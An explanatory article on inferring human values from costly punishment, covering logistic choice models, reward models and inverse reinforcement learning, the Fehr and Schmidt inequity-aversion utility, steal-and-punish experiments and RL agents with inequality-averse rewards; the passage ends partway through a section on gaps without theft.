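# Learning human values from punishment: what sanctions reveal and how to model them

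## How can punishment be evidence of what people value?

Preference learning means estimating what people value from their choices, comparisons or feedback. Economists, psychologists and the engineers who train AI systems all do it, usually with harmless examples such as which of two products a shopper buys, which route a driver takes, or which of two chatbot answers a rater prefers. But people also turn down money because the other side's share seems greedy, or spend money to take money away from a cheat. These acts are sanctions. A sanction is a response to what someone did that makes them worse off or shows disapproval. Punishment is the kind that makes them worse off.

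A system that learns from behaviour can treat a sanction as data, just like a purchase. When someone pays 10 pence to take 30 pence from a thief, the system has to work out why. If it concludes that the person likes equal payoffs, it will predict quite different behaviour next time than if it concludes that they wanted to retaliate, prevent the next theft, or uphold a rule against stealing.

### From choices to a utility function

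Almost every method of preference learning starts from a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes a person values more. Machine-learning researchers usually call much the same thing a "reward function". Nobody observes these numbers directly. According to Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, researchers who start this way assume that human preferences exist and can all be quantified and measured. They also mention a minority of economists who think measurement is close to hopeless, because people have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's. That doubt has some force for punishment, where the person punishing cares about another person's payoff and perhaps about that person's intentions.

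The logistic choice rule connects the hidden numbers to visible behaviour. It makes the probability of an act rise with the act's utility advantage over the alternatives:

P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(c)), with the sum running over every available option c.

U is the utility function, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, the person has a 50% chance of picking either one if their utilities are equal, a 73% chance of picking the better one if its utility is one unit higher, and an 88% chance if it is two units higher. AI researchers call this rule Boltzmann-rational choice, while economists and psychologists call it the Luce-Shepard rule.

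A learner applies the rule in reverse to infer what a person values from what they chose. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes the procedure in a form that covers many kinds of human behaviour. The learner first lists the options the person had, including unmentioned ones such as doing nothing. It then calculates how probable the observed choice would have been under each candidate utility function, and shifts its belief towards the candidates that made the choice probable. Suppose one candidate assigns punishing a utility two units higher than doing nothing, and another assigns it a utility two units lower. With β = 1, a single act of punishment multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by about 7.4, but with β = 0.5 it multiplies them by only 2.7. A learner that thinks people are more consistent than they are will therefore become too confident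 too quickly, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is especially harmful to the accuracy of the inferred reward.

The best-known application is the reward model, a learned function that scores outcomes or behaviour by their estimated value to people. To build one for a chatbot, developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one each rater prefers. They then adjust the model until its scores, put through the logistic rule, make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as the familiar statistical problem of estimating a hidden utility from noisy comparisons, and they point out that comparisons can only reveal differences in reward. Adding five to every score, for example, would not change any predicted choice.

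Developers then train the chatbot to score well on the reward model. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following system. Developers now train leading models in many rounds, some of which use automatic checks that answers are correct instead of human preferences. Lambert and colleagues warn against reading too much into the scores, since a reward model is a target for optimisation and may not represent anyone's values well.

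Inverse reinforcement learning works from behaviour instead of from answers to questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. The inverse problem starts with behaviour, assumes that it is at or near the best available, and searches for a reward function that would make it so. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) explains that the problem has no unique answer, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a function that scores every outcome equally fits any behaviour. Researchers therefore add criteria to choose among the candidates. They have recently applied the approach to language models too. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) recovers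 an explicit reward from expert demonstrations by training a small classifier to tell the experts' answers from the model's own.

All of these methods need an assumption about what determines people's choices, and that assumption can change the result. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) asked people to compare short stretches of behaviour in a simulated grid world. The standard assumption is that people prefer the stretch with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues proposed instead that people prefer the stretch that departs least from good decision-making, so that buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even when the ticket wins. With the same comparisons, their assumption predicted people's answers better and led to behaviour that suited people better. Learning from sanctions involves choosing among even more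 assumptions.

### Costly punishment and three standard games

Costly punishment means paying to reduce another person's payoff. The punisher pays a fee, and the target loses a fine. Experiments typically use a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:3, so paying 1 removes 3 from the target. The punisher usually doesn't receive the fine and so doesn't profit from punishing. Punishment is second-party when the punisher is the person harmed, and third-party when it is someone the act did not harm. Most of the laboratory evidence comes from three games.

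In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who rejects an offer of 20 out of 100 in effect pays 20 to fine the proposer 80. Proposers offer more in this game than in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse.

In the public goods game, several players each have some money and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among them. The group earns the most when everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own money and still taking a share of the pot. In the version with punishment, players see how much each person contributed and can pay to reduce someone's earnings. People cooperate more when they have this option.

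The third-party game adds an onlooker with their own money. The onlooker watches one player treat another unfairly or steal from them, and can pay to fine the offender, even though the offence didn't cost the onlooker anything.

### What the fee reveals

People can say they disapprove of theft without giving anything up, so a listener may reasonably discount it. Paying to punish a thief is harder to discount. Jeon and colleagues treat the choice of a perfectly consistent person, the limiting case of a very large β, as a bound on utility. If such a person pays 10 pence to remove 30 from a thief, the removal was worth at least 10 pence to them, or a third of a penny for each penny removed. If they decline, it was worth at most 10 pence. Varying the fee narrows the range. Someone who pays 10 pence but refuses to pay 15 for the same fine values it at between 10 and 15 pence.

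People's choices are partly random, so each bound is probabilistic, and a single choice is inconclusive evidence of what they value. Someone who refuses to punish may be completely indifferent to the theft, or may strongly disapprove of it but face a price just above what they would pay.

The fee is also not the only thing that can deter someone from punishing. Observers infer how much people value something from what they put up with to get it, and they consider more than physical effort. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants judged that a person wanted a food more when eating it had taken more effort. But when two people in a formal relationship bit into the same burrito, participants became more inclined to think the utensils were far away. Sharing this way was awkward, so something must have made using utensils worse.

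Sanctions have hidden drawbacks of this kind for the punisher. Molho (2020) found that people confront an offender more often when they were the victim, when they hold more power and when they value the offender more, while people with less power turn more to gossip. The risk of retaliation helps to explain this pattern. A learner that counted confrontations and ignored power would underestimate how much less powerful people mind an offence. Anonymous games with a fixed fee remove most of these drawbacks, but Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) suspect in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* that players may hold back for fear of retaliation or a bad reputation even where neither is possible.

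### The punisher's utility, the norm and the training signal

A learner might try to infer any of three things from a sanction. We have to consider them separately because evidence for one can be worthless for another.

The first is the punisher's own utility, meaning how much this person would give up to see the target lose money or a gap in payoffs close. The bounds above apply here whatever the motive.

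A learner may instead want to infer the norm that the target broke, meaning a rule that a group shares. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models norms and desires as separate causes of action. A desire belongs to one person, but a norm affects everyone in the setting, so a learner can infer it by pooling observations of several people. By the same reasoning, a learner should assign a higher probability to a shared rule when people with quite different stakes all punish the same act. A norm is also distinct from what the punisher wants, since a referee can enforce a rule that she thinks is silly.

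Finally, a sanction can serve as a training signal, meant to make a child, a thief or a robot behave differently. Jeon and colleagues argue that people who train robots reward and punish relative to what they expected, so they reject the literal reading, in which each punishment is a negative number that the robot learns to avoid. On their account, a punishment means that the trainer would have preferred the behaviour they were expecting. A trainer may therefore punish a mediocre performance from a promising robot but not the same performance from a poor one.

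Punishment is an even less dependable signal among people. In *Making sense of punishment*, de Vel-Palumbo (2023) notes that punishment often fails to educate transgressors, and tests whether their inferences about the punisher's motives play a part. Claessens and colleagues point out that in experiments, the threat of punishment can raise cooperation, but actual punishment does not consistently stop the target from cheating again. A target who thinks the punisher only wanted to get ahead may well retaliate.

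The three can diverge widely. Suppose a player with 70 pence pays 10 to cut a harmless partner from 30 pence to nothing because she enjoys being far ahead. Her choice is good evidence of her utility but misleading evidence of a norm, since her partner broke none. A partner who treated the punishment as a lesson would learn to avoid acceptable conduct. Experimenters do see people punish those who have not cheated, and even those who gave more than their share.

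### The steal-and-punish games

The usual experiments are badly suited to finding out why people punish. A player who meets a cheat typically loses money and ends up with less than the cheat. If the player can then pay one unit to take three from the cheat, doing so harms the cheat in return, might deter more cheating, and narrows the gap between them. Claessens and colleagues designed six small games to separate these effects.

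In Games A to E, another player either steals 20 pence from the participant or does nothing. In Game F, the theft is from a third player while the participant watches. The participant can then pay 10 pence to remove 30 from the possible thief, except in Game D, where paying 10 removes only 10. The table lists amounts in pence, with the possible victim's first and the possible thief's second.

| Game | Start | After a theft | After theft and punishment | What is special |
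|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70–10 | 50–30 | 40–0 | The thief remains poorer than the victim |
| B | 70–30 | 50–50 | 40–20 | The theft makes payoffs equal |
| C | 70–30 | 50–50 | 40–20 | A computer decides whether the theft happens |
| D | 70–30 | 50–50 | 40–40 | Fee and fine are 1:1 |
| E | 70–50 | 50–70 | 40–40 | The theft puts the thief ahead |
| F | 70–70, participant 100 | 50–90, participant 100 | 50–60, participant 90 | The victim is someone else |

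Most of the games change one feature of Game B. In Game C, the payoffs are the same, but the other player doesn't intend the loss, so no one is to blame. In Game D, the other player is still to blame, but punishment can't change the gap because both players lose the same amount. Game E raises the thief's starting payoff, so the victim has less than the thief after the theft. Game F changes two features, because it removes the personal injury and also produces the largest gap between thief and victim, 40 pence.

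Claessens and colleagues ran the games online with 2,010 people, in samples representative of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants played all six games in random order. In each, they decided in advance whether to punish the other player for stealing and whether to punish them for doing nothing, which made twelve decisions per person. More than four in ten participants never punished. One randomly chosen game determined the bonus. Every game was a single encounter, so punishment could not change how the target treated the participant later. Any sign of deterrence in these data therefore reflects a habit or an intention that people brought with them.

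Twelve decisions are useful because a single decision is consistent with many motives. In Game E, for example, a theft leaves the participant with 50 pence and the thief with 70, and paying the fee to punish brings both to 40. A participant might pay it to get revenge, to avoid having less than the thief, to make everyone's payoffs equal, to deter theft, to enforce a norm against harm, or to improve their standing relative to the other player. Of the nine strategies that Claessens and colleagues define, six predict punishment here. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) identifies the same difficulty in earlier work. Punishment typically does damage and also communicates that someone broke a norm, so it serves both retribution and deterrence.

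Under the logistic rule, the choice depends only on the utility of punishing minus the utility of doing nothing. Revenge, deterrence, the norm and the payoff gap may each add to this difference, and the fee subtracts from it. Watching the same person play Game E a thousand times would give a precise estimate of the total, but would not show how much each part contributes. This is an identification problem, meaning that even unlimited data from Game E could not tell one explanation from another. The parts matter because they predict different choices when the situation changes. A participant who paid in Game E only to avoid being behind will keep her money in Game B, where the theft makes the two players' payoffs equal. A participant who wants revenge will pay in both games, and one who is enforcing a rule against theft will also pay in Game F, on behalf of a stranger.

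## What does a model assume when it says people punish to reduce inequality?

Dislike of the payoff gap is the easiest to model of the motives that could lead someone to pay in Game E, because it depends only on the amounts the players end up with. A model only has to specify how much a person minds being behind or ahead, and whom she compares herself with. Economists call this motive inequality aversion, or often "inequity aversion".

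### The Fehr and Schmidt utility function

The standard version comes from two economists, Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. With two players, i and j, the utility of player i is

U_i = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

where x_i is her own money and x_j is the other player's. Alpha (α) is what each penny of being behind costs her, and beta (β) is what each penny of being ahead costs her. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the logistic choice rule, which measures consistency.) Someone with 50 pence who faces a player with 70, and whose α is 1, feels as well off as if both players had 30. If she has the 70 and her β is 0.25, she loses only 5 pence of utility to the gap.

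Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least zero, below 1 and no larger than α. A person with a β of 0.5 doesn't care whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to someone poorer. A person with a β of 1 would throw a dollar away to reduce her advantage, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. They believe that some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative, but they leave these people out because they hardly change the outcome of the games in the paper.

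With n players, each person compares herself with every other player in turn and averages the results:

U_i = x_i − [α/(n − 1)]·Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − [β/(n − 1)]·Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0), where both sums run over all the other players.

Dividing by n − 1 keeps the weight on inequality from growing with the size of the group. The formula leaves out gaps between two other people's payoffs, so Fehr and Schmidt call this kind of aversion "self-centered". This omission matters a good deal for third-party punishment.

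The assumption that people dislike being behind more than being ahead rests on older work in which people ranked pairs of payoffs, and newer evidence contradicts it. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had people choose repeatedly between two fixed divisions of money with a passive partner, and compared 526 possible utility functions. In the one they selected, aversion to being ahead was stronger than aversion to being behind. When people predicted what others would choose, they expected the opposite. A passive partner can't offend anyone, so these results may not carry over to punishment, but there is no good reason to build the older ordering into a learner as a fact.

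### When punishing pays between two players

Suppose the punisher pays a fee f and the target loses a fine F, which is larger than f. If she starts behind, and is still behind or exactly level afterwards, punishment has closed the gap by F − f. Her utility changes by −f + α(F − f), so she gains only if

α > f / (F − f).

At 1:3, the threshold for α is 1/2. It rises to 1 for a weaker punishment at 1:2 and falls to 1/4 for a stronger one at 1:5. At 1:1, punishment doesn't change the gap, so no value of α is large enough.

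If the fine is big enough to put her ahead of the target, β reduces her gain from punishing. A player who is 10 pence behind and pays 10 to remove 30 ends up 10 ahead, so punishing is worthwhile for her only if α is above 1 + β.

A player who is already level or ahead widens the gap by punishing. Her utility changes by −f − β(F − f), which is a loss whenever β is zero or positive. She could gain only if she enjoyed being ahead. At a ratio of 1:3, where paying 1 takes 3 from the target, her β would have to be below −0.5, well outside the range that Fehr and Schmidt allow. The standard model therefore can't explain the player with 70 pence who pays 10 to ruin a harmless partner.

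The same threshold applies to the ultimatum game. A responder who rejects 20 out of 100 in effect pays a fee of 20 to fine the proposer 80, so she rejects the offer if her α is above 20/60, or one third. Fehr and Schmidt write the rule as a lowest acceptable share of the money, α/(1 + 2α), which is a quarter for someone with an α of 0.5 and a third for someone with an α of 1.

The formula gives a prediction for every case in the steal-and-punish games. The table shows how the participant's utility changes, in pence, if she punishes after a theft.

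| Game | Participant's position before and after punishing | Change in utility | Does she punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 ahead, then 40 ahead | −10 − 20β | Never |
| B and C | Level, then 20 ahead | −10 − 20β | Never |
| D | Level, then level | −10 | Never |
| E | 20 behind, then level | −10 + 20α | If α is above 0.5 |
| F | 50 and 10 ahead, then 40 and 30 ahead | −10 − 5β | Never |

A victim who cares only about her money and the gap between her and the thief should let him keep the 20 pence in Game A, since he is still the poorer of the two. Game D is the 1:1 case, in which no α is large enough to make her pay to punish him. In Game E, whether she pays depends on how much she minds being behind.

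Game F uses the three-player formula. The participant is richer than both the thief and the victim, so any fine puts her further ahead of the thief, while the fee brings her a little closer to the victim. The fine cuts the gap between thief and victim from 40 pence to 10, which many people would call the fair result. But a self-centred punisher gets no benefit from that smaller gap.

Fehr and Schmidt suggest a rough distribution of α, which they chose to match rejections in ultimatum games: 30% of people at 0, 30% at 0.5, 30% at 1 and 10% at 4. With these values, 40% of participants should punish in Game E, another 30% should be exactly indifferent, and nobody should punish in the other five games except by mistake.

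### A public goods group needs several punishers

Larger groups change the calculation, because a punisher also compares herself with people who didn't cheat. Suppose that four players start with 20 units each and that each unit in the common pot returns 0.4 to each player, as in Masclet and Villeval's *Punishment, Inequality and Emotions* (2006). If three players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot pays 24 to each player. The free rider also keeps his 20, so the payoffs are 24, 24, 24 and 44.

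Suppose Ann, one of the contributors, is considering paying 1 to remove 3 from the free rider. The table shows what she can expect, depending on what the other two contributors do.

| Who punishes | Ann | Other two contributors | Free rider | Ann's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 | 24, 24 | 44 | 24 − 20α/3 |
| Ann alone | 23 | 24, 24 | 41 | 23 − 20α/3 |
| The other two | 24 | 23, 23 | 38 | 24 − 14α/3 − 2β/3 |
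| All three | 23 | 23, 23 | 35 | 23 − 12α/3 |

If Ann punishes alone, she narrows her gap with the free rider by 2 units but falls 1 unit behind each of the other contributors. Her gaps add up to 20 both before and after, so punishing doesn't reduce the total inequality she faces, and it leaves her worse off by the fee whatever her α is.

Ann's incentive changes if the other two are going to punish anyway. If she holds back, she stays further behind the free rider and also finishes ahead of her two allies, which she dislikes if her β is positive. Joining in changes her utility by −1 + 2α/3 + 2β/3, so it raises her utility only if α + β is above 1.5. If only one of the others punishes, the sum has to be above 3.

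Fehr and Schmidt derive a general condition for when the threat of punishment is credible, and it gives the same answer. Write c for the fee per unit of fine and n′ for the number of people prepared to punish. Each of them must satisfy

c < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (n′ − 1)(α + β)].

With c = 1/3, n = 4 and n′ = 3, the denominator is 3 + α − 2β, and the condition reduces to α + β > 1.5. With n′ = 1, the condition becomes 1/3 < α/(3 + 3α). No α satisfies this, because the right-hand side is always below one third, so a lone punisher in a group of four needs a better rate than 1:3. At 1:5, which Fehr and Schmidt take as the rate for most punishment in an earlier experiment by Fehr and Gächter, an α of 1.5 is enough.

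If the three punishers carry out the plan, each spends 2.5 to reduce the free rider's payoff by 7.5, and all four players end with 21.5. The free rider would have earned 32 by contributing like everyone else. A selfish player who foresees this contributes, so nobody is punished. An observer would see no sanctions, even though the willingness to impose them keeps the group cooperating.

The punishers must also want to contribute, which at a return of 0.4 requires a β of at least 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 40% of people have a β that high, and that these are the same people who have an α of 1 or 4. They calculate that about 61% of randomly formed groups of four contain enough potential punishers to sustain full cooperation at 1:5, but only about 20% do at 1:3. The model's predictions are therefore very sensitive to the price of punishment, and they also depend on what people expect others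 to do. At 1:3 Ann should keep her money if she expects the others to keep theirs, however high her α is, so a learner that sees her do nothing can't conclude that she is indifferent to inequality.

A 1:1 rate rules out punishment in this game as well. Masclet and Villeval note that a contributor who punishes alone leaves her gap with the free rider unchanged and falls behind the contributors who don't punish. Even if the other two contributors also punished, she would gain from punishing only if β were above 1.5, and Fehr and Schmidt cap it at 1.

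### A rival model compares one's share with the average

*ERC* (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2000), short for equity, reciprocity and competition, assumes that people care about their own payoff and their share of the group's total money. For a given payoff, a person in a group of n is happiest when her share is exactly 1/n, and she doesn't care how the others divide the rest.

The models are hard to tell apart with two players. In Game E, punishing raises the participant's share from 42% to 50%, so she may well pay to do it. She doesn't punish in Game B, because her share would rise from 50% to 67%, or in Game D, because she would pay 10 pence and her share would stay at 50%.

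Their predictions differ in Ann's group. She has 24 of a total of 116, or 20.7%, and would like 25%. At 1:5, paying 1 to fine the free rider 5 raises her share to 20.9%. Fining a fellow contributor raises it by the same amount, because only the total matters. (At 1:3 her share falls slightly, whomever she fines.) Fehr and Schmidt raise this objection, and *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005) makes it against every theory in which people compare themselves with the group's average or total, because such theories can't explain why contributors aim their punishment at defectors. This is a serious defect for a learner, since whom people punish is the most informative thing about a sanction.

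Fehr and Schmidt also criticize the rival model for assuming that very small departures from equality do not lower a person's utility. If that were true, proposers in an ultimatum game would nearly always offer slightly less than half, but an equal split is the most common offer in most experiments.

### What the model rules out

Both utility functions depend only on payoffs, not on what anyone did to produce them. A participant who loses 20 pence to a computer's random choice should therefore respond just as she would to a thief, which is why Games B and C share a row in the table. Both predictions in that row are "never", so a sharper test would have a computer take the 20 pence in Game E. People with an α above 0.5 should then pay to fine a player who has done nothing wrong.

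The model predicts that people will fine any richer person at that price, even if nobody took anything. Someone with 50 pence who meets a stranger with 70 should pay 10 pence to fine the stranger 30, leaving both with 40. The steal-and-punish games can't test this, because the participant never meets an innocent player who has more than she does. They do test the model's predictions that a poorer offender goes unpunished (Game A) and that a rich onlooker stays out of other people's quarrels (Game F).

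If α and β are stable traits, values estimated from a person's choices in one game should predict their choices in another. Fehr and Schmidt propose this as one of the most interesting tests of their theory. A preference learner relies on this prediction whenever it applies what it has learned to a new situation.

Fehr and Schmidt also allow an interpretation of α that weakens these predictions. Their model doesn't explain why α is positive. People might dislike the gap itself, or they might see a hostile intention in an act that leaves them behind and want to punish that. In the second case α reflects both the gap and the intention, and Fehr and Schmidt accept that it may then change when a random device replaces a deliberate choice. They cite an experiment by Blount (1995) in which responders demanded more from a proposer who had chosen the offer than from one who hadn't. This interpretation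 makes the model harder to refute but much less useful to a learner, who would need a new α for every kind of situation. Theories of reciprocity instead include the intention in the utility function. Fehr and Schmidt knew of one, by Matthew Rabin, but didn't use it because it covered only two-player games and was much harder to apply.

### Why economists took it up

EconPapers, an index of economics research, counts 5,577 citations of *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. Even Shaked (2005), a harsh critic, grants in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* that the paper's idea appealed to economists from the start.

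People use the model partly because it is convenient. It adds only two parameters per person to ordinary self-interest, and anyone who can write down a game's payoffs can work out the model's predictions. By comparison, the function that Stanley and colleagues settled on has seven parameters.

Inequality aversion also reconciles results that had seemed to conflict. Fehr and Schmidt report that in public goods games without punishment, 73% of players contribute nothing in the final round. When Fehr and Gächter allowed punishment, about 80% contributed everything. Neither simple selfishness nor simple generosity explains both results. If people are averse to inequality, the same people can behave both ways. Contributors dislike being exploited, so they stop contributing when they can't punish free riders and fine them when they can.

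The model's fit across many games is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. In one market game, several sellers compete for a single buyer, who ends up with all the gains from trade. The model correctly predicts this, but it does so for every α and β, so the result is no evidence that anyone is averse to inequality. Fehr and Schmidt also chose their spread of α and β to match the ultimatum game, and they describe their check on the other games as crude. The formula fails in the dictator game, where it implies that people give away either half the money or none. In one experiment, about 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt fix this by letting the dislike of being ahead grow faster than the lead, which makes the formula more complicated.

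The model can still predict a group's average behavior well, even if it misdescribes why each person acts.

### Artificial agents with inequality-averse rewards

Researchers in reinforcement learning used the formula for a different purpose, to get artificial agents to cooperate. Agents that each maximise their own reward tend to ruin the resources they share. In a game called Clean Up, for example, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave some uneaten.

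Hughes and colleagues (2018) added the two Fehr and Schmidt penalties to each agent's reward. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, set out how this works. The original formula compares final payoffs, but in a long game the reward at a single moment shows little about who is ahead. Each agent therefore carries a running score that fades with time:

e_j(now) = d·e_j(one step ago) + r_j(now)

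Here r_j is the reward that agent j has just received, and d is a number below 1. If d is 0.9, an apple worth 1 still counts for about 0.35 ten steps later. Agent i learns to maximise its own reward minus α times its average shortfall in these scores and minus β times its average lead.

Losing reward for being ahead gives an agent a reason to take its turn cleaning the river, while losing reward for being behind gives it a reason to punish greedy neighbours, which it does in Commons Harvest by firing a beam at them. So α leads agents to punish, as it does in Game E, but here a programmer chose its value.

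These agents need to know what every other agent earns, and few real settings provide that information. Mohamed and colleagues remove this requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same predictor to what the others see and do, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. The running score also unfairly makes an agent that has just cleaned the river look poor, even though apples are about to grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues' version can correct this by adding an estimate of future earnings.

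In Clean Up, inequality-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards collected more in total than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Commons Harvest, the agents that saw the true rewards collected the most in total, but nearly all of the extra went to a single agent. The estimates were also least accurate in that game, partly because a large penalty connected with the beam dominated what the predictor learned.

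In the main experiments, every agent valued the same events equally, so a good predictor of an agent's own reward also predicted other agents' rewards well. When agents value different things, the estimate measures how well off agent i would be in j's position. The estimate may then include an inequality that j doesn't experience, and a high α gives i a reason to punish j for it.

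## Do people punish to make payoffs equal?

If people punish to close a payoff gap, they should pay to fine a richer person who has done nothing wrong. They should also leave an offender alone when a fine can't bring the two payoffs closer. Ordinary cheating games test neither prediction, because the cheater both does harm and gets ahead. Experimenters have therefore built games with only a payoff gap or only an offence.

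### Unequal incomes that nobody chose

Dawes, Fowler and colleagues (2007), in *Egalitarian motives in humans*, put people into groups of four and gave each person a random income. Everyone could then pay 1 unit to add 3 units to another member's income or to take 3 away. They decided before seeing what the others had done, and the groups changed every round. People mostly reduced the incomes of the richest members and raised those of the poorest. Nobody had stolen anything or refused to contribute, so there was nothing to retaliate against. Johnson and colleagues (2009) then found that people who reduced high incomes in this game were also more willing to punish free riders in a public goods game.

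Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, suggests another explanation. The players knew that everyone was about to hand out additions and deductions. They may have expected the rich to be stingy with unearned money and fined them in advance. Bone and Raihani (2015), in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality*, point out that all four players acted at once. Nobody could work out how much to spend to make incomes equal, so the amounts they spent don't show what outcome they wanted. Dawes and colleagues also couldn't compare the dislike of inequality with the desire for revenge, because their game gave nobody a reason for revenge.

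Children provide similar evidence. Blake and colleagues (2015) offered food to pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in seven societies, and let one child accept or refuse the division for both. Children in every society often refused when they would get less than their partner. A child who gives up 1 item so that her partner loses 4 is in effect fining someone who has done nothing. Marczyk answers that an adult proposed the division, so the children may have been trying to get a better offer from him.

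### Thefts that leave the victim ahead, level or behind

Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, kept the offence the same and varied the gap. They recruited 560 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and gave half of them 70 cents and the role of potential victim. The other player started with 10, 30 or 70 cents and could take 20 from the victim, who could then pay 10 to remove 30. A theft therefore left the victim 20 cents ahead of the thief, level with the thief, or 40 cents behind. (Games A and B of the steal-and-punish games copy the first two of these situations.)

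Overall, 24% of victims punished a thief, while 12% of players who had lost nothing also punished. Theft increased punishment only when it left the victim with less than the thief. Raihani and McAuliffe concluded that people punish because they dislike having less than a cheat, not merely to avenge a loss. But each of the six groups contained only about 47 potential victims, so the study could have missed a moderate desire for revenge.

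Bone and Raihani ran a much larger version with 2,456 potential victims in the United States. They could buy up to four punishment points at 5 cents each. Each point removed 15 cents from the other player in one condition and 5 cents in another. When a point removed 15 cents, 4% punished a player who hadn't stolen, 19% punished a thief who ended up no richer than they were, and 34% punished a thief who ended up richer. Theft thus raised the punishment rate by 15 percentage points even when the victim didn't end up poorer than the thief, and ending up poorer raised it by another 15.

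The amounts people spent also suggest two motives. Punishers who were behind most often spent exactly enough to make the payoffs equal. The Fehr and Schmidt formula predicts this for anyone whose α is above 0.5, since each point closes 10 cents of the gap until the players are level and opens a new gap after that. But punishers who were already level or ahead most often chose the harshest fine available, which the formula rules out. Houser and Xiao (2010) had seen similar severity when punishers paid a fixed price for a fine of any size. Victims in that study most often punished as hard as they could and finished ahead.

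*Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* (Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani, 2016) tested a further 2,400 people to explain why victims had seemed not to care about revenge in the 2012 study but had in the later one. It first examined two differences in method, the size of the victim's starting payoff and the cost of punishing relative to it. Neither made a significant difference, but the participants' country did. The 2012 sample had included 130 potential victims in India and 97 in the United States, while the later study's sample was entirely American. In the new data, 11% of Americans punished a thief when they weren't behind and 27% when they were. The figures for people in India were 19% and 50%, but unless the theft put them behind, they punished people who hadn't stolen about as often as thieves.

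Bone and colleagues found the same patterns when they split the old data by country. The title of the 2012 paper therefore claims too much, at least about Americans. Two of the people who wrote that paper also helped correct it. The Indian result is less certain because it rests on 176 potential victims, and nobody knows which of the many differences between the two groups produced it.

### Fines that cannot close the gap

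Falk and colleagues ran a three-player prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but everyone earns more if all three cooperate. When two players cooperate and one defects, each cooperator earns 24 tokens and the defector earns 44. In one group, punishment worked at a 1:1 ratio, so each token a player spent removed one from a defector. Of the 47 cooperators in this group, 28 (59.6%) punished defectors. In a separate group, where each token spent removed 2.5, 50 of 73 (68.5%) did. Punishers took about 8 tokens from a defector in both groups, so those at 1:1 spent roughly two and a half times as much for the same reduction.

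At the 1:1 rate, where each token spent removed only one, people who only wanted to narrow their gap with the defector would have kept their money. Falk and colleagues conclude that retaliation, the desire to harm people who acted unfairly, is the most important motive. They also tested whether people care only about their share of the group's total. At the more effective rate, each token spent removed 3⅓ tokens from a cooperator but fewer from a defector, so anyone who only wanted a bigger share should have fined cooperators. But 45 of the 73 cooperators fined only defectors, and another 5 fined both.

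A third player complicates the conclusion, as Bone and Raihani point out, because 1:1 punishment can still make the whole group's payoffs less spread out. Suppose one cooperator pays 8 to take 8 from the defector. The payoffs change from 24, 24 and 44 to 16, 24 and 36. The punisher is still 20 behind the defector and is now 8 behind the other cooperator, so she is worse off by Fehr and Schmidt's measure. But the standard deviation of the three payoffs falls from 9.4 to 8.2. Someone who cares about the spread of the group's payoffs could therefore approve of the fine. (The sum of the three gaps stays at 40, so this depends on how she measures inequality.)

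This can't happen with only two players. In Bone and Raihani's game, when punishing cost as much as it took from the target (1:1), 3% of people punished non-thieves, 6% punished a thief who hadn't got ahead, and 10% punished one who had. Some people evidently will pay just to harm a thief, but far fewer than in Falk and colleagues' experiment. The difference is partly because the 59.6% in that experiment includes only people who had cooperated themselves, about half of the participants. The 28 who fined defectors were 30% of everyone in that condition.

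### Gaps without a theft

Marczyk noticed that victims in Raihani and McAuliffe's experiment fell behind only when they were also robbed, so the experiment couldn't show whether the gap alone would have led anyone to punish. He gave 309 Americans 100 points each and told them about another player, who didn't exist. This player either took 20 points from them, destroyed 20 of their points without gaining anything, or collected 20 extra points at nobody's expense. Participants could then remove 30 points from the other player for free. The table shows how many did.

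| What the other player did | Participant still ahead | Level | Participant behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took 20 points | 39% | 47% | 75% |
| Destroyed 20 points | 53% | 51% | 63% |
| Gained 20 points harmlessly | 19% | 14% | 18% |

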